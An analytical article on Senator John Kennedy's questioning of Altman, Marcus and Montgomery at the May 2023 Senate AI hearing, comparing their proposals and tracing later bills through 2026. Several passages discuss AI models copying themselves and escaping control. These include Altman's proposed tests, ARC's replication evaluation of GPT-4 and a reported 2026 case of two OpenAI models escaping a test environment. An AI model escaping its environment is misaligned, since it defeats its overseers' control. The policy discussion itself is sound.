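# Senator John Kennedy's questioning of Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery at the May 2023 Senate hearing on AI

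## The hearing and the proposals on the table before Kennedy spoke

On 16 May 2023 three witnesses testified to a US Senate subcommittee about how the government should regulate artificial intelligence. They were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, an executive at IBM; and Gary Marcus, a retired professor and a well-known critic of current AI. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each of them to name, in plain English, two or three rules they would impose. He then asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, and Altman replied that he had no equity in OpenAI. In May 2026 Altman was cross-examined in court about that reply.

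Kennedy was the eighth senator to ask questions that morning. The witnesses had already taken positions in their opening statements and under questioning from Senator Lindsey Graham, and their answers to Kennedy are hard to follow without knowing those positions.

### The subcommittee and the people in the room

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT a little under six months before, and Hawley remarked that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier. Blumenthal opened by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned the voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words.

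In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal calls the session the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI". Regret over social media came up throughout the morning. Blumenthal told his colleagues that Congress had failed to act on social media in time and now faced the same choice. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

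Blumenthal swore the witnesses in, as is the committee's custom. The printed record marks this with a bracketed note, while *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, gives the wording of the oath, a promise to tell the whole truth. Altman was therefore under oath when he described his proposals and his pay. Each senator then had seven minutes, which partly explains how often they interrupted.

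Kennedy, a Republican member of the subcommittee, is a lawyer who was elected to the Senate in 2016 and re-elected in 2022, according to Voteview's *KENNEDY, John Neely (1951-)*. He had previously served five terms as Louisiana's state treasurer, overseeing the state's multi-billion-dollar investment portfolios, according to his Senate office's *Getting to know John Neely Kennedy*.

Altman had cofounded OpenAI and run Y Combinator, a company that backs startups, from 2014 to 2019. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which had released GPT-4, its most powerful model at the time, in March. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* that Altman dined with dozens of lawmakers on the eve of the hearing.

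Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and co-chaired its AI Ethics Board. She also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. IBM sells AI to businesses, not to the general public, which she repeated several times when senators asked about chatbots.

Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded AI companies. He had also signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Later in the hearing, he said he had signed it to draw attention to the problems and did not think a pause was realistic.

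### What each witness asked for

Altman spoke first. He said that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, but that such voluntary efforts would not be enough as models grew more powerful. He suggested that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain capability threshold. Under licensing, a developer would need a government permit to build or release certain AI models, and the government could withdraw that permit. The permit would apply to the model itself, regardless of how customers later used it.

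A great deal depends on the threshold for licensing, which Altman's opening statement did not specify. After Kennedy's turn, he told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for future models as the field moved towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across the board), and not for what models could do at the time. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for a definition, he said that the easiest line to draw was the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He would prefer a list of capabilities, though, and offered two off the cuff: a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, and a model that can help create new biological agents. The first is hard to square with his answer to Hirono, because a threshold based on persuasion might well have covered products already on the market. Marcus had already pointed Hawley to a study, not yet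 peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views.

Montgomery instead proposed a four-part scheme for what IBM calls precision regulation, which means regulating particular uses of AI according to their risk rather than regulating the technology itself. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) explained the idea with the example of a wrench. People can use one to assemble a desk or build an airplane, but the rules for desks and airplanes are not based on the wrench.

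- Different rules for different risks. A chatbot that recommends restaurants should face lighter rules than a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job.
- Clear definitions of risk. The government should publish guidance on which uses are inherently high-risk, judging in part by how bad the harm could be and how likely it is.
- Transparency. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can reach a human being instead. Developers should disclose how a model performs and what data they trained it on.
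- Impact assessments. Companies that use AI for high-risk purposes should test it for bias and other effects on the public, and attest that they have done so.

Montgomery also wanted every company active in AI to appoint a lead ethics official and set up a body like IBM's ethics board. She wrote that regulating AI in isolation from its applications would be "a serious error" that would arbitrarily hinder innovation.

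Altman's licensing scheme would require the developer of a powerful model to get permission before anyone used it. Under Montgomery's proposal, most of the duties would fall on the organization using the model, such as a bank judging loan applications, and would depend on that use. An exception is her demand that developers disclose training data, which applies to the model however it is used.

Just after Kennedy finished, Hirono objected to this approach. She said the same tool that writes a joke can write material for election fraud, and she did not see how a rule based on use would tell the two apart. Her objection is fair for general-purpose chatbots, whose makers cannot list the uses in advance, but much weaker for a system that someone has bought to screen job applicants.

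Marcus spent most of his roughly five minutes on harms. He described one chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a nonexistent newspaper article, and another that had coached a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man. He proposed that independent scientists get access to AI systems before companies release them widely, as part of an evaluation resembling a clinical trial. In the longer run, he wanted a neutral international body for AI safety, modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run jointly.

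Marcus was the first witness to bring up money. He told the senators that "missions drift", quoting OpenAI's founding promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and saying that seven years later the company was largely beholden to Microsoft.

Durbin then asked Marcus which existing agency could handle this. Marcus said the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission could do some of it, but he thought the country probably needed a new Cabinet-level organisation because there were so many risks and so much expertise was required. He also wanted an international agency, though he admitted that how to get one was "over my pay grade". Altman broke in to support him and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

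### Graham's round

Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was the ranking member of the full Judiciary Committee but did not sit on the subcommittee. He began with lawsuits. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, and Graham described a mother who could not sue after her child was bullied to death through an app. All three witnesses agreed that companies should be liable when AI harms people. Altman added that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. When Graham asked whether he could sue OpenAI under existing law, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise.

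Graham then listed three ways to protect consumers from a product: statutes, courts and agencies. He said nobody can just build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission governs how it is built and requires a licence. He asked whether tools like Altman's should need one too. "Yes," Altman said. "We've been calling for this." Graham then asked whether the simplest and most effective approach was to have an agency more nimble than Congress oversee the industry. Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic, and Marcus said "Absolutely."

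Montgomery said that she "would have some nuances" and that Congress should build on what was already in place. Graham interrupted to say that no working agency existed. She conceded that none regulated the technology, so he asked whether there should be one. "I don't think so," she said, and tried to go on, but Graham cut her off with "So, IBM says we don't need an agency. Interesting." He asked whether a company should need a licence to produce one of these tools, and she answered, "some of them, potentially, yes." She started to explain that Congress first had to define the risks, but he moved on. He told her he could not understand how anyone could think that perhaps the most transformative technology ever did not need an agency.

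Finally, Graham told Altman that Congress should empower an agency to issue licences and take them away, and that the prospect of going out of business would give companies a reason to behave. Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have this power.

Altman and Marcus both favoured an agency and licensing, but they differed on which systems should need a licence. Senator Peter Welch later counted the witnesses as roughly two for a licensing agency and one against. Graham never asked Marcus about licences, and Marcus's "Absolutely" was an answer about an agency. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, his June answers to senators' written questions, Marcus (2023) called for licensing all deployed generative AI systems, together with watermarks that identify their output, so that investigators could trace harms back to a company. Altman wanted permits for a few very capable models and told Ossoff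 that he did not want to hold back startups or open-source developers. Marcus thought small research deployments might need little more than registration.

Montgomery's "no" was less firm than Graham made it sound. A few minutes later, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked whether the European Union's draft AI Act was the right approach. She said that the act's sorting of AI products by level of risk fitted precision regulation well. Then, without being asked, she returned to the agency. She said she did not want to slow down regulation of risks that already existed, and that existing regulators had made clear they could act within their own domains. O'Brien likewise noted that US agencies had promised to crack down on AI products that broke civil rights and consumer protection laws.

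Coons replied that those regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. "Absolutely," said Montgomery, and then, "Correct."

That concession weakens her case but does not defeat it. If existing agencies need more money and new powers, Congress has to legislate either way, and relying on them is no longer an option that works today. Strengthening agencies that already have staff and cases might still be quicker than founding a new one. In her written answers in June, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) set out IBM's later position. She proposed a mechanism for finding harms that existing regulators have no power to remedy, and wanted expert agencies to enforce the rules in place of private lawsuits. Marcus wanted his proposed national agency to find such gaps, so the two disagreed less about the problem than about whether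 it needed a new body. Montgomery had moved some way towards accepting one even before the hearing ended. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised, nimble agency alongside the existing ones, she said "Oh, absolutely."

No senator had yet made Montgomery, Altman or Marcus set out a short list of specific rules. Coons used the rest of his time to ask Marcus which international body should convene talks on AI, and Blumenthal then called on Kennedy.

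## Kennedy's request for concrete rules and the three answers

Kennedy began by asking the witnesses to assume three hypotheses. The first was that many members of Congress do not understand artificial intelligence. The second was that this may not stop Congress from "plunging in with enthusiasm" and regulating the technology in a way that hurts it. The third was that there is likely a "berserk wing of the artificial intelligence community" that could, on purpose or by accident, use AI to kill everyone and "hurt us the entire time that we are dying". He then asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three reforms or regulations, "if any", that they would bring in if they were queen or king for a day.

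The first two hypotheses are reasons for Congress to hold back, and the third is a reason to act. A good answer therefore had to be simple enough for non-experts to write into law without damaging the technology, and it also had to address the risk of catastrophe.

### Montgomery's answer

Montgomery went first and started with transparency and explainability (being able to tell why a system produced a given result). Kennedy asked what she meant by transparency. She answered fairly concretely that companies should disclose what data they trained a model on and how the model performs. But she also mentioned "continuous governance", and he asked, "Governance by whom?" She offered technology governance, organizational governance, and rules and clarification from Congress. He asked, "Which rules?" and told the panel that this was their chance to explain how to get it right.

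Montgomery then turned from what companies should disclose to what the law should cover, saying the rules should focus on the use of AI in certain contexts. When Kennedy asked for an example, she pointed to the European Union's draft AI Act, which would outlaw some uses as too dangerous. Kennedy asked whether Congress should first pass a law that allows AI for some uses and forbids it for others. She didn't quite say yes, replying, "We need to define the highest-risk uses of AI." When he asked if there was anything else, she listed impact assessments, transparency again, making companies show their work, and protecting training data.

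Montgomery had told Kennedy how to go about writing rules, but she had not named any use that Congress should restrict. In her written testimony, she had singled out law enforcement investigations and credit applications as uses that raise particular concern, and said that organizations deploying high-risk systems should keep monitoring and re-testing them. She could have told Kennedy in plain English that "a bank must test its loan software for bias before using it, and keep testing it" and stayed well within IBM's position. When Blumenthal asked near the end of the hearing which uses deserved a ban or especially strict rules, she named misinformation and the need to know what content AI had generated, but again proposed no ban.

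In fairness to her, Kennedy interrupted her far more than he interrupted the other two, and she had no earlier answer to learn from.

### Marcus's answer

Kennedy told Marcus to be specific and not to "just use concepts". Marcus gave him a numbered list.

1. A safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for drugs. If a company is going to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it."
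2. A nimble monitoring agency that follows AI systems after release as well as before it, with authority to call them back.
3. Research funding for AI that can reason about what it is doing, and for AI safety more generally. He mentioned "AI constitution", a reference to training a model on a written set of principles, which Coons had brought up a few minutes earlier.

Kennedy liked the first item, though he said he wasn't sure he agreed with it. Marcus replied that Kennedy hadn't asked for three items he would agree with.

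Marcus's third proposal, for funding, puts no duty on any company, unlike the other two. He made it because he thought current technology was poor at behaving ethically and honestly. If he was right, a review that kept bad systems off the market would still not produce a good one. Kennedy cut him off to hear from Altman while he was still explaining why the money should go to trustworthy models and not just bigger ones.

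### Altman's answer

Altman answered last and finished his list without interruption. He proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences and enforce safety standards. Those standards would focus on whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself and escape "into the wild". A model would have to pass specific tests before anyone could deploy it. Finally, he would require audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency, who could say whether a model met the stated thresholds.

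*Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) describes a preliminary evaluation of GPT-4 in which the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could carry out certain autonomous actions. The nonprofit found that the versions it tried were ineffective at replicating on their own.

Altman presented these tests as a response to Kennedy's third hypothesis, but they fit it only partly. Kennedy had described people who use AI to kill, whereas a test for self-copying looks for a model that escapes human control. The capability Altman later suggested to Ossoff, helping to create new biological agents, is much closer to what Kennedy's "berserk wing" might want.

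Kennedy asked for the information in writing, and Altman promised to send it. Kennedy then drew a laugh when he asked Altman, "Would you be qualified, if we promulgated those rules, to administer those rules?" Altman said, "I love my current job." Kennedy asked whether anyone else would be qualified, and Altman said OpenAI would be happy to send recommendations.

Kennedy asked about Altman's qualifications, but Altman answered as if he were turning down a job offer, so he never said whether he thought he was qualified. Kennedy had not offered him a post and could not have, since the president nominates the heads of federal agencies. Kennedy then moved on to how much money Altman made.

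### The written follow-up

After the hearing, Kennedy sent written questions to Altman and Marcus. The table of contents in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record lists none from him to Montgomery.

Kennedy used two of his three questions to Altman to hold him to his promise. In one, he asked for a list of the dangerous capability evaluations OpenAI used. In the other, he asked for "a specific list of tests that a model has to pass" before deployment, which is nearly word for word what Altman had said Congress should require.

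Altman (2023) replied on 22 June in *Questions for the Record*. He more or less answered the request for evaluations by enclosing the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's published account of the model's risks and what the company had done about them. The card fills about sixty pages of the printed record, and Altman directed Kennedy to the pages that list the safety challenges and describe the tests.

He described a review process rather than a list of tests that a model must pass, and called it a snapshot of a method that OpenAI was constantly refining. A new model goes through extensive testing, while a small change to an existing one gets only some of the tests. A safety board examines any model that is likely to be significantly more capable than its predecessors. OpenAI "will sometimes set specific targets", such as how often a model must refuse a certain kind of request. At other times the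 company judges whether its understanding of the risks is stable enough to call the model safe.

Altman had urged Congress to require by law something that his own company did not have in that form. This is defensible, because he wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were all still working on standardized tests, and a legal requirement might have sped up that work. But an agency that opened in 2024 would have had no agreed test to use. If Kennedy's first hypothesis was right, Congress could not have written one either, and the job would have fallen largely to the companies.

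The written version was also softer than the spoken one. Altman still supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models, but now alongside registration and disclosure, and he said licensees "could be" required to assess risks before deployment. He had told Kennedy that the first thing he would create was a new agency, but neither his written testimony nor his written answers propose one. His written answers to Kennedy don't mention independent audits or recommend anyone to administer the rules.

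Marcus, by contrast, added detail. In his last set of answers, which went to Kennedy judging by its place in the printed record, he turned the FDA comparison into a procedure. A company planning a large-scale release would have to submit a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to release. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Marcus also wanted audits after release to look for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, with government backing to make companies comply. He suggested the FDA's organization chart as a starting point for the new agency, with a commissioner at the top and directors for different kinds of AI, such as chatbots and driverless cars, or for different risks, such as cybercrime and market manipulation. He cautioned that he was no expert on structuring agencies.

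### The three schemes side by side

With gaps in the spoken answers filled from the witnesses' other statements, the proposals compare as follows.

| | Montgomery | Marcus | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is regulated | Particular uses of AI, most strictly the riskiest | Systems about to reach a very large public | Models above a capability threshold |
| When | Before and during a high-risk use | Before wide release, and afterwards | Before release, and possibly before training |
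| Who checks | The company itself, which attests to the results; existing agencies enforce | Outside experts, then a monitoring agency | A new agency and independent auditors |
| What sanction | None named to Kennedy, though the EU law she cited would outlaw some uses | No release, or a recall | No licence, or loss of the licence |

Suppose a company has built a chatbot more capable than any other on the market and wants to offer it to 100 million people. One of its first customers is a bank that plans to use it to sort loan applications.

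Under Altman's scheme, the company needs a licence, possibly before it starts training, because his opening statement covered the development of models as well as their release. The agency tests the chatbot for hazardous abilities, and auditors confirm the results. If the chatbot passes, the company can sell it to anyone, regardless of how the bank plans to use it.

Under Marcus's scheme, the company submits a safety case and waits for the reviewers. They might tell it to release the system to fewer people at first. Marcus said later in the hearing that a release to one million or ten million people could expose problems before the system reached 100 million. If the chatbot later gives people dangerous medical advice, the agency can recall it.

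Under Montgomery's scheme, the company publishes information about its model's training data and performance, then launches the model without asking permission. The bank has most of the duties. It must test the system for bias, attest that it has done so, tell applicants that they are dealing with AI, and keep re-testing.

If one of the 100 million users asks the chatbot for help making a pathogen, Montgomery's scheme is the weakest of the three, because no organization has deployed the chatbot for that purpose and nobody has assessed the risk. Altman's tests are meant to detect, before a model goes on sale, whether it could give that help. Marcus's reviewers might also detect this, if they thought to look. But Montgomery's scheme is the most useful of the three for the loan applicant whom the bank wrongly turns down.

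Altman's and Marcus's schemes would treat some systems differently. A chatbot that reached 100 million people but was no more capable than its rivals could fall below Altman's threshold and not need a license, while Marcus would require a full review. Altman would require a license for a very powerful model used by only a few researchers, but Marcus might require little more than registration.

Marcus and Altman both wanted the government to be able to withdraw a system after release. That works when a company runs the model on its own computers, as OpenAI does. Altman said in his written testimony that OpenAI shares the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. When a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, an agency can punish the developer but can't get the copies back. Neither man raised this problem with Kennedy.

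### Hirono's doubt about licensing

Mazie Hirono, the Hawaii Democrat who spoke next, said she couldn't imagine a licensing scheme that would cover "the vastness of this game-changing tool". She asked whether Altman and Marcus had in mind something like the Federal Trade Commission or the Federal Communications Commission. She was worried about harms already happening, and mentioned a viral fake picture of Donald Trump being arrested.

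Altman suggested a rule that generated images must carry a label. Hirono pointed out that this didn't require a licensing scheme. Altman agreed, and said he wanted licensing for the far more powerful systems to come. This answers her objection about vastness, since an agency could run a scheme for a handful of future models. But it also means licensing would have done nothing about the fake picture or most of the senators' other complaints that morning.

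Marcus answered more broadly that researchers could not yet make AI recognize every kind of harm, because developers train models on labelled examples of harmful content and new cases may not resemble those examples. He therefore wanted outside scientists to judge whether a product's benefits outweighed its harms before it was licensed. His example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that lets a language model act on the internet and work with source code. He thought an external agency should demand reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product.

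Auto-GPT is a harder case for Marcus's scheme than he acknowledged. As he said, OpenAI didn't make it. Someone else built it within weeks of an OpenAI release, so a review of OpenAI's own product could not have examined it, because it didn't exist yet. To catch it, the agency would have to review what outside programmers build on top of a model as well as the model itself. There are a great many such programmers, which brings back Hirono's problem of scale. The monitoring agency Marcus proposed to Kennedy seems better suited to this case than the review before release.

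### Hawley's warning and the case for lawsuits

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Political scientists call this regulatory capture. Marcus had already warned Senator Peter Welch about it, describing rules that do little except keep out small companies that can't afford to comply. Altman had told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, because a burden his company could handle might be too much for a smaller one.

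A high licensing threshold helps with that part of the problem because it leaves startups alone, but it doesn't stop big companies from gaining influence over the agency. Kennedy's exchange with Altman shows how easily that could start. Kennedy asked the head of a company that the rules would govern to supply the tests, and then asked him who could administer them. The independent auditors Altman proposed would offer some protection if someone other than the companies chose and paid them. Blumenthal was also worried about expertise, and said Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientists.

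As an alternative, Hawley wanted Congress to create a broad private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies themselves without waiting for the government to do so. Anyone harmed by medical or election misinformation from an AI system could bring a case, alone or in a class action.

Altman asked if people couldn't already sue OpenAI. Hawley said no federal law guaranteed the right to sue for harm from generative AI. Altman thought other laws probably covered such harm but agreed that clearer rules and consumer protections would be good.

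Marcus objected that the plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and would be too slow, since litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked if he really thought it would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did. Hawley argued more persuasively that the threat of being sued changes how companies behave long before any verdict, and he asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion. Marcus said he did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he still worried about gaps in the law. A court can deal with one false statement about one person, but he saw no good legal way to handle billions of pieces of misinformation from a single source.

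Blumenthal then suggested to Montgomery that the duty of care she favoured would fit with a private right of action. "Yes, that's exactly right," she said, adding that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is responsible today, whether it relied on an AI tool or a person. Her agreement is hard to reconcile with her written answers three weeks later, in which she preferred agencies to private lawsuits. She also wrote that AI needed no new liability framework because existing common law could address most of the questions. Perhaps she had meant to endorse only the duty of care at the hearing, but Blumenthal had named the private right of action in the same sentence.

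Hawley's proposal would work well for the rejected loan applicant, because the victim is identifiable, the loss is measurable and there is a bank to sue. It is much weaker against Kennedy's third hypothesis, because no one would survive to sue if someone used AI to kill everyone. The prospect of a lawsuit might make a developer more careful, but it would not deter someone who intended that outcome.

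## How the press received the exchange and what became of the proposals

Reporters in May 2023 wrote more about the mood of the hearing than about the rules the witnesses proposed. The Verge's *Congress hates Big Tech — but it still seems optimistic about AI* (2023) described a "largely friendly tone" towards Altman, very different from how lawmakers had treated Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok. As one example, it said Kennedy had sounded Altman out about a job with any regulator Congress might set up.

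Kennedy asked whether Altman would be *qualified* to administer the rules, but The Verge reported the slightly different question that Altman had answered. Asking a chief executive whether he is qualified to police his own industry might be a compliment or a trap, and it isn't clear from the laughter in the room which Kennedy intended. His question about Altman's pay soon afterwards was not especially warm.

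The Verge did not mention Montgomery or Marcus, so its readers learned of Altman's licensing proposal but not the alternatives. It was more perceptive when it wrote that Altman had "latched onto" the idea of a new agency. Graham had pressed the idea first, and Altman never proposed it in writing.

Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media* attributed the friendliness to Congress's past failures with technology companies, saying the hearing felt at times as much about making up for them as about reaching any conclusion on AI. Senators who regretted missing their chance to regulate social media were questioning an executive who was asking for rules.

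Common Dreams' *Mainstream Media Gives Congress an Unearned Redemption Arc on AI* (2023) was harsher about both Congress and the press. It objected to headlines in Wired and The New Yorker that portrayed lawmakers as eager to regulate AI but unsure how. It argued that many of those lawmakers owned shares in big technology companies, which gave them a strong incentive to leave AI unregulated. The article carried a photograph of Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had traded Alphabet and Microsoft shares while sitting on a House science subcommittee. Beyer later sponsored one of the toughest AI bills in Congress, so the incentive mattered less in his case than the article implied.

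Kennedy's request for names is open to a similar objection, since a company should not help choose its regulators. There was still a decent case for listening to Altman. Few people outside the leading companies knew how to test these models in 2023, and he was proposing an agency that could shut down his business. But a licence for future models would have placed no burden on OpenAI that year, and he could change his mind before Congress acted.

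### Altman's return to the Senate in May 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI. He had suggested licensing and testing in his 2023 opening statement, but this time he proposed no rules for AI companies. According to the transcript in Lima-Strong (2025), *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, he put his script aside and talked about growing up in St. Louis during the internet boom. He said he wanted the AI revolution to happen in America too, and urged the senators to "set our policy in a way where that continues to happen".

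The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, had just attacked the kind of regime Altman once asked for. Cruz complained that "many in the industry foolishly have supported" audits, risk assessments and similar measures. He credited light regulation of the internet in the 1990s for America's lead, and said that the American economy, about the same size as Europe's in 1993, was now more than 50% larger. This is weak evidence against licensing, because Cruz himself attributed the gap to shale oil and gas as well as technology, and Europe's regulations cover much more than a permit for a handful of very capable models would.

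Altman then called one form of regulation "disastrous", though accounts differ on which one. Lima-Strong describes it as a requirement that developers vet their systems before release. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, describes it as a requirement for government approval before release. Wildeford's version seems more likely, because Altman told Senator John Hickenlooper at the same hearing that OpenAI already used independent safety evaluations, so he probably wouldn't have called vetting itself disastrous. But requiring government approval before release is licensing, and two years earlier Altman had told Kennedy that he would first create a licensing agency.

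Altman was unenthusiastic even about voluntary standards. Senator Maria Cantwell asked about having the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology set AI standards. "I don't think we need it," Altman said. "It can be helpful." When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether a risk-based approach was the best way to regulate, he said it made a lot of sense to him. That sounds closer to Montgomery's 2023 position than to his own that year, although "risk-based" is vague enough to describe both.

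R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* quotes Altman's worry about having to comply with "50 different sets of regulation", one for each state. This complaint is more consistent than his others with what he told Kennedy, because a single federal licence could have solved the problem if Congress had let it override state law.

Altman came closest to explaining himself when Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether he wanted no regulation at all. In Zvi's account, Altman replied that some policy was good but could easily go too far, and that "as I've learned more about how the world works, I'm more afraid" of that happening. He didn't say what he had learned, but added that people want products that are generally safe, and that nobody boarding an airplane thinks about doing the safety testing themselves. The example was odd because federal regulators certify an airliner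 before it carries passengers.

Others gave political explanations. The R Street Institute thought the change of administration was probably part of the reason, since Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden's executive order on AI with one about American dominance. Axios (2025) reported that the tone on Capitol Hill had shifted dramatically towards little or no regulation. Zvi guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

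The timing fits that explanation, but it would also fit a sincere new fear of overregulation. Altman's later statements are a bit more informative. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of rival company Anthropic, said that the industry must slow down, and Altman agreed the same day, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. By early December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling for standards to keep people in control of the future.

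Altman asked for rules in 2023, resisted them in 2025 and supported restraint again in 2026, each time in line with the politics of the moment. The last change can be read more generously, because he had told Hirono that he wanted licensing for models much more powerful than those of 2023, and such models existed by 2026. But that doesn't explain his resistance in 2025, when models were also more powerful than at the first hearing.

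### What Kennedy did, and what Congress did not

Kennedy reportedly introduced a bill with Schatz in July 2023 to require labels on AI-generated content. The bill was much narrower than anything the witnesses had proposed to him, though Altman had suggested labels for generated images to Hirono a few minutes after Kennedy's questioning.

The subcommittee's own proposals stayed closer to the testimony it had heard. GZERO Media's *AI comes to Capitol Hill* describes a draft bipartisan framework for AI regulation that the subcommittee released that autumn, just before Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, met privately with technology executives. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework included licensing by an independent oversight body. On 29 September 2025, Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act with one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor. Legisletter's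 *S. 2938* records that the bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, the kind of risk that Altman's second proposal to Kennedy was meant to catch. Within days, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act in an emergency.

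Kennedy's version, the AI Emergency Button Act, left that decision to the companies. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a vote if no senator objects. He warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, could in the worst case put a model beyond human control.

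Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. The next day Paul told reporters that regulating "an entire industry" in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to Fox News's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

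In 2023 Kennedy had worried about Congress plunging in with enthusiasm and regulating something it did not understand. Paul was now making much the same argument against him, while Kennedy had shifted to his own third hypothesis, that AI could cause a catastrophe. Paul's example would be a good objection to a rule covering all AI. It is less convincing against one limited to advanced models, provided that the law clearly defines which models count. Altman had also had difficulty drawing that line when Ossoff asked him to define his licensing threshold.

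Kennedy's bill also would have required less than Altman or Marcus had proposed. It required no permit or outside review before release, and it let each company decide when to use the shutdown switch, whereas Marcus had wanted an agency with the power to recall a system. A company might hesitate to shut down its most profitable product, and a switch on its own computers might not stop a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

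On the day Paul blocked the bill, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies in writing to Senate leaders. The coalition wanted "the government, not AI companies," to set binding safety standards, and it wanted mandatory, independent audits. The letter is a fair summary of what was wrong with asking OpenAI to supply the tests and suggest who should run them, though it wasn't about Kennedy's 2023 exchange with Altman.

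Kennedy had chosen a small bill partly because he thought nothing larger could pass. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader one "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably until the new Congress. He told Fox News that he saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for doing anything. In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

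### The federal bills of December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI (the most capable models), none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws.

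| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The developer needs government approval | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

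The MONITOR Act is the closest to what Altman told Kennedy he wanted. It would create a new regulator, require a licence for advanced models and have outside experts check them. It is also the clearest example of the government approval that Altman opposed in 2025. Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law, so a Republican White House has already moved some way towards licensing without Congress.

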